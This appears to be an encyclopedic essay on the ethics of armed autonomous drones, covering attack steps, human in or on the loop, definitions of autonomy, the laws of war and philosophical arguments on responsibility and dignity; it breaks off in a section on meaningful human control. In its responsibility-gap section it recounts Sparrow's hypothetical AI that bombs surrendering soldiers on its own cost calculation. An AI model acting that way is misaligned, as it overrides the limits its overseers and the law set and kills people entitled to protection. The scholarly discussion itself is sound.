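# The ethics of armed autonomous drones: stopping a lethal attack and human oversight

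## Armed drones, degrees of autonomy and the rules of attack

Armed drones are uncrewed aircraft that carry a weapon or are themselves the weapon. For most of their history, a crew on the ground has watched the camera feed and decided when to fire. Some can now operate as autonomous weapon systems, which means that once activated, they select and attack targets without further human intervention.

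The ethical dispute over armed autonomous drones is partly about whether people may hand the decision to kill to a machine at all, and partly about what oversight they must keep if they do. Diplomats and ethicists often call this oversight "meaningful human control", a contested phrase for people keeping enough knowledge, time and power over an attack for it to remain their own act. One proposed test of this control is shot reversibility, a person's ability to stop or divert an attack after it has begun and before it does harm. Assessing that test takes some knowledge of how an attack unfolds, who performs each part and what the rules of war require of the attacker.

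### The steps of an attack

NATO doctrine divides an attack on a target that appears at short notice into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging, exploiting and assessing, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The steps can be described more simply for one drone and one target. A person or a machine finds an object in the sensor picture and identifies it. The object is then tracked as it moves, so that the weapon hits the same object that was identified. The remaining steps are the decision to attack, the release of the weapon (or the start of the dive, if the drone is the weapon), its guidance to the point of impact, and an assessment of what it hit.

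When there is time, NATO planners do much of the targeting work before any drone takes off. They list a possible target, test the intelligence about it, check that the law allows an attack and ask a commander for approval. The legal check may come weeks before the strike, so the crew must still confirm, just before firing, that the object they are aiming at is the one on the list.

People still carry out nearly all of these steps when they use a remotely piloted aircraft that fires missiles, though software may handle take-off, landing and navigation. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his 2023 evidence to the UK Parliament, Christian Enemark saw no serious ethical problem with this automation as long as people perform the "critical functions" of selecting targets and firing at them.

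A loitering munition circles while it searches for a target and destroys itself in the attack. The term describes how the weapon flies, not who decides to attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the Altius 600 and 700, made by the American company Anduril, as examples of drones whose makers and users restrict some of the drones' autonomy. Both can recognise and track targets by themselves, but according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to engage or break off.

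Other small drones need a person to choose the target and can then fly the last stretch alone. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine sent quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and the drones' software could correct their flight path after they lost the radio signal and detonate them on impact. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could also pursue a selected target after the link failed, so these kinds of drone overlap.

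The standard example of a drone that chooses its own target is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed to destroy air-defence radars. Before launch, people set a search area and load a library of hostile radar signals, which serve as the drone's target profile. The drone circles, compares each signal it detects with the library and dives on a match. Saxon observed in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016) that the last human decision is to launch. The manufacturer's publicity described autonomous detection and attack, but in 2015 a spokesperson told Saxon that a person was always in the loop when the company's systems acquired targets.

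A radar signal makes an unusually good target profile because emitting it is what makes the object a hostile radar. Sari contrasts this with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb whose software learns what a type of target looks like. Such a weapon matches visual features that serve as proxies for the legally relevant facts, so it can be no more reliable than those proxies. The Russian V2U may be closer to this second kind of weapon. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition after Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and attack targets without an operator.

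A rough division of the work looks like this, though individual models differ:

| Step | Remotely piloted aircraft with missiles | Loitering munition with an operator | Drone that guides itself over the last stretch | Drone that chooses from a target profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew | Drone, with operator watching | Operator | Drone |
| Identify | Crew | Drone suggests, operator confirms | Operator | Drone |
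| Track | Crew, with software | Drone | Operator, then drone | Drone |
| Decide | Crew or commander | Operator | Operator | Drone, within limits people set before launch |
| Release | Crew | Operator | Operator | Drone |
| Guide | Missile, sometimes with the crew's help | Drone | Drone | Drone |
| Assess | Crew | People, using another sensor | People, using another sensor | People, using another sensor |

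### In, on and off the loop

A person is in the loop if the weapon needs that person's approval for each attack. A person on the loop supervises, and the attack goes ahead unless that person stops it. A person off the loop (many writers say "out of the loop") can neither approve nor stop an attack once the weapon is activated. Enemark compares the first two arrangements to traffic lights. A green-light system doesn't fire until a person tells it to, and a red-light system attacks within a set time unless a person tells it to stop.

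These labels describe how a weapon is used as much as its hardware. Anduril has marketed the Altius with an operator on the loop because it can fly the whole mission by itself, but its users have reportedly kept the operator in the loop. STM, the manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2, states that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. After a 2021 United Nations report described the Kargu-2's use in Libya without a data link between operator and munition, some analysts concluded that it had attacked autonomously, which STM disputes. The United States does not require a person in the loop, although many people believe it does. Horowitz set out to correct this belief in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

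The boundary between on the loop and out of the loop is harder to fix than the definitions suggest. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a certain area. Although its commander can switch it off, the entry classifies the gun as out of the loop because a person's ability to monitor and react is so much weaker than the machine's. That seems right, so an off switch puts a person on the loop only if they have a real chance to use it.

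The term "in the loop" also fails to distinguish between approving an attack and being able to call it off after approval. The operator of a drone that guides itself over the last stretch of its flight is plainly in the loop when choosing the target, but if the link then drops, the operator can do nothing for the rest of the flight.

### Three definitions of an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon had dropped "human". The change matters little because the directive defines an operator as a person. More important for classification, the 2023 definition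 expressly includes weapons under an operator's supervision, as DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The American category therefore includes weapons with a person on the loop as well as weapons with no one in or on it. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

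The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses almost the same core definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines a weapon as autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, striking when sensor readings fit a general target profile. The weapon need not contain any AI, and the definition covers mines and some loitering munitions. Autonomous navigation does not make a weapon autonomous in this sense, and neither does locking on to a target that people defined beforehand.

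The UK wording that Enemark quoted, from 2018, was much more demanding. It required an autonomous system to be capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction" and of deciding on a course of action without depending on human oversight. The Harpy meets the American definition because it selects and attacks a radar with no operator involved, and it meets the ICRC's because a match with a target profile triggers the attack. It falls outside the British wording because comparing radio signals with a list involves no understanding of anyone's intent. Enemark thought that wording would cover only weapons controlled by some highly sophisticated future AI, and he presumed that the Ministry of Defence had such weapons in mind when it said it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous weapons. On that reading, the ministry could have bought Harpies without contradicting its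 statement. Enemark recommended bringing the UK definition closer to the other two.

### What it means to select a target

The American and ICRC definitions both depend on the verb "select", but Sari's paper shows that its meaning is unsettled. When an operator tells a drone to attack a certain type of enemy vehicle in a certain valley, the operator chooses the type and the drone picks out the individual vehicle. If "selecting" covers both acts, even an autonomous weapon does only part of the selecting. If it covers only the drone's act, the definition obscures the operator's contribution.

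Sari prefers the wider meaning of selection, a long narrowing of candidates through many checks, some of which people perform even when the weapon is autonomous. A weapon sent against a particular target that people have already chosen selects nothing in this sense, however advanced its steering. At the other extreme, a drone that runs the entire process, from gathering intelligence to legal approval, is unrealistic for now, because even headquarters with far more computing power have not automated all of it. The weapons that matter fall between these extremes, with people setting a category of target and the weapon finding targets that belong to it. Sari therefore wants negotiators to ask which tasks people do before activation and which they leave to the weapon.

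*Warfare* distinguishes selection from engagement differently, treating a radar's detection of an object as selection and the judgment that the object is a viable target as engagement. Sari's usage fits the official definitions better, since the ICRC uses "engage" to mean applying force to a target.

In the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the chair's draft of 5 June 2026 follows a similar division of labour. A weapon can count as autonomous even if people determined the characteristics of its targets in advance, but not if those planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". The word "group" is open to interpretation. Just Security gives the example of a swarm of drones launched against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover.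 If the drones then search the area for single tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation, it is no longer clear that a person selected the targets.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

A remotely piloted drone sends pictures to its operator and receives commands by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies so that the receivers can no longer pick out the signal. For a small drone, the risk of jamming tends to be greatest close to the target, where the operator is far away and enemy jammers may be near. Software that tracks the target and steers the drone over the last stretch removes much of this weakness, so armies that lose drones to jamming have good reason to install it.

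Jamming is a weaker reason for letting a drone choose its own target than for letting it finish a flight without a link, because the operator may have picked the target before the link failed. The reason is stronger where jamming cuts the link before anyone has seen a target. An army must then either stop searching that area with radio-controlled drones or send drones that search by target profile. The V2U reportedly operates in such areas.

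Jamming is one reason to give weapons autonomy, and speed and staffing are others. Ships carry automatic guns such as the American Phalanx because a crew may not react in time to incoming missiles, and Anduril advertises teams of drones under a single operator. Jamming differs from these because it also prevents a human supervisor from intervening. When the link to a drone with a human on the loop fails, the drone continues without oversight unless its makers or users have set it to break off the attack at that moment.

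### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, places three basic duties on the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, whatever the weapon.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. A camera may detect a rifle, but Enemark points out that this does not establish who is carrying it or why. That person may be an enemy soldier or a herdsman guarding his animals. Even a soldier's status can change within seconds. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is *hors de combat* and no longer a lawful target.

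Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Two radars of the same model may send out the same signal, one from an empty hillside and the other from beside a crowded block of flats. A Harpy's library would match both equally well, but the attacker has to weigh the two cases differently. Sari argues that nobody can finish weighing harm against advantage before knowing which radar the drone will strike and what surrounds it. Enemark adds that there is no common unit for measuring a life against a military gain.

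Precautions put the other two rules into practice. The attacker must verify the target, limit civilian harm, and cancel an attack that proves unlawful. Rocket launchers as a class are military objectives, to use Sari's example, but the attacker must still do everything feasible to find out whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. The law does not require certainty, and armies set the threshold differently. Norway's manual requires that an object be more likely than not a lawful target, while France's calls for reasonable certainty. Before launching a drone with a target profile, people have to turn such a standard into a confidence level for the software.

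Lawyers disagree about whether people can finish the whole check before launch. The ICRC holds that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. Sari answers that nobody can verify a particular object before the drone has found it. If so, part of the duty remains after launch, and either a person still in contact with the drone or the drone's own software has to complete it.

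## Whether a machine may be given the decision to kill

If a drone's software makes the final check on a target, its output determines whether someone dies. Many philosophers and diplomats think it is wrong to kill this way, however good the software is. Others think it is permissible, and that armies should sometimes do it.

Some objections to letting a drone decide to kill are about mistakes, which better engineering could reduce. Others would apply even to a drone that never hit the wrong target, and only these could rule out autonomous killing permanently.

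### Sparing soldiers needless risk

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, made the best-known moral argument for armed drones in his 2010 article *Moral Predators*. He was writing about remotely piloted aircraft, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who orders another person to pursue a good goal should not expose that person to lethal risk that does nothing to achieve it.
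2. For some missions, a remotely piloted drone would achieve the goal as well as a crewed aircraft, without wronging anyone else.
3. A commander with a just mission of that kind should therefore send the drone.

E-International Relations summarises the conclusion as saying that a government that owns such drones and refuses to use them neglects its duty to protect its own people. Strawser saw nothing new in the distance between pilot and target. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes a passage in which he places drones in a long history of weapons that move soldiers further from their enemies, and most people accept the earlier ones.

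The duty to keep soldiers out of unnecessary danger depends on their goal being good. A writer in The Brooklyn Rail (2016) agreed that it is negligent to put soldiers in such danger, but found the duty less compelling when their orders serve an unjust objective. Another objection is that a war is not a fair fight if only one side risks death. Strawser's defenders can answer that fairness in war means following its rules, and that an army with a just cause does not owe its enemy a reasonable chance of winning.

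Strawser's argument does not yet support autonomy, because the crew of a Reaper, a large American drone that carries missiles, can sit in the United States while the drone flies over Iraq. Handing the decision to fire to software makes them no safer. Extending the argument to autonomous drones requires the further claim that autonomy itself keeps soldiers out of danger. This is plausible where jamming cuts the radio link, since an army without a drone that can find its own target may then have to send a patrol or a crewed aircraft. It is also plausible for small drones, whose operators often have to stay nearby to keep radio contact.

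The extended argument also requires that an autonomous drone not protect soldiers at someone else's expense, which is much harder to establish. Strawser himself has argued against autonomous weapons, claiming with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins that moral reasoning cannot be reduced to a set of rules and that machines cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects their case and finds nothing wrong in principle with autonomous weapons.

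In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that an army may use autonomous weapons only if enemy civilians then face a lower risk of unjust death than they would if the army were made up only of people. The army must also make the risk with these weapons as low as technology allows. Soldiers may not make themselves safer by putting enemy civilians in greater danger.

Fewer deaths in total would not be enough to meet this standard. To show why, Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a small risk of death and a government can choose how to reduce it. Lenman described policies E and F, and Simpson and Müller added G and H.

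| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it leaves a million people with five times their original risk, and nobody could justify that to them. Policy G benefits people unequally, but everybody is at least as safe as under E. Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to G, with the army's own soldiers in the group that faces no risk and the enemy's civilians in the group whose risk falls. Policy H would be fairer, but no available weapon spreads the risk that way.

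This account of what the missing premise would have to be seems sound, but it doesn't show that the premise is true. Simpson and Müller call the question of whether *r2* would be lower "deep and difficult".

### Whether machines could fight more lawfully than soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), is the best-known advocate of the view that it would be lower. His argument has this form:

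1. Soldiers regularly break the laws of war, and fear, anger and the wish to stay alive are among the causes.
2. Engineers could build machines that lack these weaknesses and observe the battlefield better than people do.
3. Such machines would harm fewer civilians than soldiers do.
4. There is therefore good moral reason to develop them.

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's office on troops who had served in Iraq. About 10 per cent of the soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade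 who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

A machine would feel no anger and would not need to defend itself. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching man is armed may shoot first to be safe, but a commander can have a drone wait and risk losing it. According to an article in IEEE Spectrum, robots can thus "assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant". In 1988, the American warship *USS Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Arkin attributes the mistake partly to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He argues that machines need not share this tendency and could combine reports from many sensors faster than a person could. They might also observe the soldiers beside them and report crimes.

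The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall short, though it relies on what they were willing to admit. It contains no evidence about machines. Arkin acknowledges this, and he lists software that can tell combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems". His claim is a forecast that depends on engineers solving these problems.

Taking emotion out of the weapon would also leave some causes of atrocity in place. Arkin's own list of the reasons civilians die in war includes punishment, profit and strategic usefulness. He observes that such thinking is alien to machines, but the people who launch them can still think this way. A drone without emotions will carry out their order to kill civilians if its software allows it.

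### Objections that better technology could answer

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a long-standing critic of autonomous weapons, thinks that Arkin underestimates how hard it is to recognise a lawful target. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he gives the example of a drone that has to tell a man with a rifle from one with a metal tube or a folded umbrella, from any angle and in any light. It would also have to find and count the unarmed people nearby, including children, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the civilian harm was excessive.

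Sparrow's point about context has held up better than his doubts about machine vision, which has improved a great deal since he wrote. A camera can correctly identify a retired tank in a playground without the system recognizing that the tank is there for children to climb on. Judging whether an attack is proportionate also requires knowing what its success would contribute to the campaign and whether there is a less harmful way to achieve it.

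Sparrow nevertheless concedes more than many critics do. He thinks much of the difficulty disappears if armies use autonomous weapons only in narrow settings and against certain kinds of target, and that objections about recognition cannot show that every such use is wrong. He does not expect their use against insurgents or against infantry in cities to be ethical for the foreseeable future.

In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*, Leveringhaus (2022) agrees that tanks, submarines and radar stations are more realistic targets than people, but worries about accidents. An autonomous tank could run over a civilian on its way to a lawful target, and an autonomous submarine could mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. He suspects that precise weapons have made armies reckless, because commanders who trust a weapon use it in crowded places where something is bound to go wrong. He concludes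 that launching an unpredictable weapon is also reckless, except in very remote places.

Leveringhaus also compares autonomous weapons to landmines, which go on killing after a war is over. An army might be unable to recall a machine it has no contact with. This worry applies more to submarines than to drones, since a drone in the air soon runs out of fuel or battery power.

Defenders can reply that soldiers are unpredictable too. Leveringhaus answers that machines are unlikely to do better at present, and that a fully armed weapon system can cause far more damage than one soldier. Both answers are about current performance, and he accepts that engineers may one day reduce the risk of accidents.

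Miller (2025) argues that a machine cannot perceive innocence or mercy, so programmers have to give it physical signs to look for instead. For example, they might tell it to shoot only at two-legged figures that wear light blue uniforms, carry weapons and are not close to other figures. When the machine learns from experience, it gets better at following these signs, but its grasp of the morality behind them does not improve. Miller expects that nobody will find signs that reliably match moral facts.

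That expectation is reasonable for surrender or for the status of a man with a rifle. It is less convincing for the radar signals the Harpy looks for. These are an unusually reliable sign, though they provide no information about the people living nearby. Better technology could therefore answer the objection about mistakes for some targets and places well before others, if it ever does.

### The responsibility gap

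Sparrow's earlier and more famous objection is about responsibility, and it does not depend on how often machines make mistakes. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined a sophisticated AI directing an aircraft to bomb a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine is working properly and has registered the surrender, but it attacks anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asked who should stand trial in the pilot's place.

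1. An army may use a weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths that result.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills on its own decision, the only candidates are the programmer, the commander and the machine.
3. It would be unfair or pointless to hold any of them responsible.
4. An army may therefore not use autonomous weapons.

Sparrow argues that respect for the enemy requires someone to be responsible for their deaths. In his view, killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and their families are entitled to know who is responsible and why it happened. He also argues, on practical grounds, that courts cannot enforce the laws of war if they cannot identify the culprits. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, but rejects weapons that typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause.

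Simpson and Müller retrace Sparrow's reasoning about who could be held responsible. He argues that the programmers built the machine to learn and to act in ways they did not script, so they can no longer predict or control its conduct. The commander ordered the mission, but an autonomous weapon, unlike an artillery shell, makes its own choices. She is more like an officer whose subordinate disobeys, who is responsible for her orders but not for the subordinate's crime.

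Holding a machine responsible makes sense only if it can be punished, and punishment requires something that can suffer or have its desires frustrated. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the objection that there is no appropriate subject of punishment. Sparrow thinks that if engineers built a machine that could suffer, its life would probably matter morally too, and an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die instead of a soldier.

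The machine in this story is far more sophisticated than any drone now in use. Sparrow gives it something like beliefs, desires and values of its own, and he says that ordinary "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions that other long-range weapons don't. Arkin uses "autonomous" much as the Pentagon does and explicitly excludes free will and moral agency, so the two men are partly arguing about different machines. But even without desires, software that adapts to its surroundings may kill someone whose death nobody foresaw, so a more modest version of the problem applies to weapons that armies could build today.

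Miller replies that people can know that a weapon is unpredictable even if they cannot know what it will do. If commanders and politicians knew, or should have known, that a drone might kill the wrong people, and they launched it anyway, they are responsible when it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same knowledge share that responsibility. Miller gives the example of a conventional drone strike. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts confirm it from close-up video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. None of them kills the man alone, and all are jointly responsible for his death. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also looks to the military chain of command to determine who is responsible.

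Simpson and Müller use one of Sparrow's own comparisons to argue against him. Sparrow likened autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can act for themselves but are too immature to bear the blame. Simpson and Müller accept the comparison and point to the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that abducted and armed children in central Africa. Joseph Kony, the group's leader, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for the killings those children committed. Giving a deadly task to someone who isn't competent to perform it is negligent, and whoever does so is responsible for what follows.

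This reply works for a commander who launches a drone she knows is unreliable. The case of a commander who launches a thoroughly tested drone that still occasionally kills a civilian is less clear. Simpson and Müller approach that case by analogy with civil engineering. An engineer designs a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods, an inspector checks it, and drivers have to respect the weight limit. A builder who puts too much sand in the concrete is to blame if the bridge collapses as a result, but nobody is to blame if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge.

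Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons should have a required level of reliability, with regulators, engineers and commanders each answering for their part in meeting it. Some wrongful deaths would remain even if everyone had done their job. In their example, a weapon that attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants might be permissible, and no one would be to blame for the non-combatant's death. Their account therefore narrows Sparrow's responsibility gap but does not eliminate it. They accept the remaining gap, provided that the weapons put civilians at less risk than a human army would have.

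Whether a machine may be given the decision to kill depends on what the dead person's family is owed. The family could learn who approved the weapon and what error rate those officials tolerated, and they might receive compensation. Leveringhaus notes that the United States paid the families of Afghans killed by Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who had left his base without permission and gone on a shooting rampage. A state can therefore answer for deaths it did not order. But the family would not find anyone who had decided that this particular person should die, and Sparrow thinks the absence of such a person is part of what makes mines and weapons of mass destruction immoral.

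Leveringhaus also questions whether a killing is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for it. Some philosophers judge a killing by the killer's intentions, and others by whether the target had become liable to attack, for instance by posing an unjust threat. On the second view, an enemy who is about to fire may be killed by a person or a machine. That is a fair point about lawful targets, but it does not apply to Sparrow's case, because soldiers who have surrendered are no longer liable to attack.

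More capable machines would not remove the responsibility gap by themselves, and they might widen it if they were also harder to predict. Institutions have a better chance of narrowing it by assigning responsibility to particular roles before anyone deploys the weapon, as Miller suggests. Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected armies to drop the requirement eventually because a person slows the weapon down. Jamming has since given them another reason to drop it.

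### Dignity and the power to refuse

In 2019, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a ban on machines that can take lives without human involvement, calling them "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant". Leveringhaus objects that repugnance is not an argument, because people feel disgust at harmless things and none at some that do great harm.

The dignity argument, whose best-known defenders are Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful executions, and the philosopher Peter Asaro, tries to give a reason for the feeling:

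1. Whoever decides that a person is to die must be able to grasp what it means to take a life, or the killing violates that person's dignity.
2. A machine cannot grasp this.
3. It is therefore wrong to let a machine decide who is to die.

Better sensors would make no difference to this argument. Miller gives some support to the claim about machines, writing that they are not conscious, feel no pain and care about nobody, so they cannot respond to compassion or justice as reasons. He concludes that states should prohibit weapons that a person cannot override, and he finds it hard to see why anyone would design one, though there are military reasons to do so. One is jamming, and Sparrow's 2016 article mentions another, that submarines have to stay out of radio contact to avoid detection in combat.

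The best reply to the dignity argument is that other weapons don't understand anything either. Leveringhaus describes a soldier who fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions. The shell may kill any or none of the soldiers there, and nobody may ever know why one died and another lived. A programmer who sends an autonomous weapon against enemy combatants has already decided to kill. The machine only picks one combatant over another, which is no more of an insult than happening to be where the shell lands.

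Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that the soldier with the mortar at least knows what death is, because he could die himself. Leveringhaus answers with the example of the NATO pilots who bombed Serbian targets during the Kosovo war. They flew at 15,000 feet, released their bombs at set coordinates and never saw the people below. He doubts that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. Either killing at such a distance also violates dignity, which leads the argument towards pacifism, or autonomous killing does not violate it.

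Defenders of autonomous weapons gain less from comparing them to landmines than to shells. Like a shell, a mine has no understanding, but most states have agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. Someone who thinks autonomous drones violate human dignity can accept that mines do too.

Sparrow's 2016 article makes a subtler version of the argument. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he holds that even in war people owe each other a kind of respect as human beings, and that an army which leaves the killing to robots fails to show it. He acknowledges that the lack of respect is plain only if the robot is the killer. If it is just the means by which a commander kills, the charge depends on what people take such a killing to express, which is largely a matter of convention. He still thinks that conventions matter enough to justify a ban, and compares them to the decent treatment of enemy dead,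 which is partly a convention but still binding. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a published response, argues that the line he draws between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

Sparrow's position is defensible, but it makes the objection less permanent than it first appears. If soldiers and civilians came to regard autonomous drones as a kind of artillery, using them would no longer express contempt, even if the technology stayed the same.

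Leveringhaus thinks the unease about machines comes instead from the fact that a person can refuse to kill. Pity or mercy has often led soldiers to spare enemies they were entitled to shoot. A weapon with no one in or on the loop allows no such change of heart once it has picked a human target. Arkin cites interviews conducted during the Second World War with 400 American soldiers, of whom only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have since disputed those figures. Arkin presents them as a sign of how hard it is to turn people into fighters, but on Leveringhaus's view such reluctance is worth keeping.

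Leveringhaus concedes that a combatant has no right to mercy, so its loss might be acceptable if autonomous weapons saved a great many lives, but he places the burden of proof on those who want to use them. His argument also bears directly on shot reversibility. If an autonomous attack is wrong because nobody can revise the decision to kill, a supervisor who can still stop it removes at least part of the wrong. Being able to stop an attack would not make the machine understand death, so it could not satisfy anyone who fully accepts the dignity argument. Leveringhaus adds that a supervisor's chance of overriding the weapon may be "vanishingly small".

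### Whether riskless force makes war easier to start

Strawser argues in favour of drones because they keep soldiers out of danger. Critics argue that this same protection threatens peace. Governments hesitate to fight partly because their own people may die, and drones remove that risk. The critics conclude that governments with drones will use force more often, and that some of that force will be unjust.

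One common reply is that every new weapon has made killing easier by increasing the distance between the fighters, and E-International Relations raises the question of how a drone differs from an arrow. The difference is surely one of degree, but it is large, because archers had to march to the battle and the enemy could shoot back.

Leveringhaus gives a better reply, which is that it is hard to establish whether drones cause wars that would not otherwise have happened, just as nobody knows whether the United States and the Soviet Union would have gone to war without nuclear weapons. Even if drones did cause more wars, some of those wars might be just. He is more concerned about small, secret uses of force that escape public scrutiny. Autonomy adds to this concern, because a stealthy drone that needs no radio contact could enter another country, destroy a laboratory and leave little sign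 of who had sent it.

Enemark (2023), in *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones*, reported that 19 states had carried out drone strikes and 29 had imported armed drones, but these figures don't show how many of the strikes replaced a riskier operation and how many replaced no operation at all.

That distinction matters for Simpson and Müller's test, which compares an army that uses autonomous weapons with an army of people fighting the same war. If the government would otherwise have stayed at home, civilians would have been at peace, and even a very accurate drone puts them in more danger. Better technology could make this worse, because governments are more tempted to use a cheaper and more accurate weapon, and only limits on when they use it would help.

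### Protective and offensive uses

Enemark proposes limits of this kind. He does not regard armed drones as evil in themselves, but he thinks that obeying the law is only a minimum, and he asks their users to accept five further principles:

- **Combined Arms.** A state uses armed drones only together with ground troops, crewed ships or crewed aircraft.
- **Urgent Other-Defence.** It uses them only to protect people who face an immediate threat of serious harm.
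- **Operator Discretion.** An operator may refuse to take part in a killing that he or she reasonably believes to be wrong.
- **Human Agency.** People keep meaningful control over the selection and engagement of targets.
- **High Transparency.** The state discloses where, why and how it uses its drones, and with what effects, as far as security allows.

Combined Arms is Enemark's answer to the worry that drones make it too easy to go to war. A government that has to commit crews or troops alongside its drones cannot fight without risking its own people. This requirement conflicts with Strawser's principle if those people are there only to be at risk. Enemark could reply that the danger serves a purpose, because it makes their government think harder before it attacks, but that would be uncomfortable to tell the soldiers.

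The principle of Urgent Other-Defence rests on a distinction between protective and offensive uses of drones. A protective strike helps soldiers or civilians who are under attack, while an offensive one kills someone far from any fighting who may not be about to harm anybody. Enemark finds protective strikes easier to justify because they save people in immediate danger, and he reports that drone operators often take pride in them.

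In *Moralities of Drone Violence*, Enemark (2023) describes a strike of each kind. France carried out its first drone strike in Mali in late 2019, to support commandos under attack by fighters on motorbikes. In January 2020, an American Reaper killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and nine other people on a quiet road near Baghdad airport. The US government called the killing defensive and said Soleimani had been planning attacks, but the defence secretary acknowledged seeing no specific evidence of a threat to American embassies. Almost any government can describe its attack as protective, so Enemark's distinction is useful only if "immediate" keeps its ordinary meaning, as he insists it should.

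Enemark wrote these principles for reusable aircraft such as the Reaper, and they would leave little room for autonomous weapons. Operator Discretion cannot apply when no operator takes part in the attack. Human Agency requires that a person be indispensable to selecting and engaging the target, which excludes the Harpy. People who reject that requirement could still accept Enemark's preference for protective strikes, but it is hard to combine with Sparrow's advice to limit autonomous weapons to narrow settings and suitable targets. A drone defending a patrol under fire in a village would have to tell fighters from residents at close range. The radar that a Harpy attacks is much easier to recognise, but destroying it averts no immediate threat unless it is guiding missiles at someone. Automatic guns that shoot down missiles heading for a ship come closest to satisfying both conditions.

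## Choosing a standard of human control

Anyone who demands meaningful human control, as Enemark does, has to decide what counts as control. The main proposals differ so much that a drone nobody is watching satisfies some and fails others.

Suppose an army believes that enemy air-defence radars, mounted on lorries, are operating somewhere in 10 square kilometres of farmland around a village. A commander launches a loitering munition that searches for them in the same way as the Harpy, for up to two hours, and nobody can contact it after launch. If the area is square, each side is a little over three kilometres long, and a lorry moving at 20 kilometres an hour can cross it in about ten minutes. The commander may know where a radar is at launch but not where it will be, or who will be near it, when the munition finds it.

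### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase to the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, in a paper on UK policy. The group wanted people to have this control over "individual attacks". According to Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, the paper set three conditions:

- **Information.** Operators and planners know enough about the target area, the mission and the weapon's effects, and they know why a particular object has come up as a possible target.
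- **Action.** A person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

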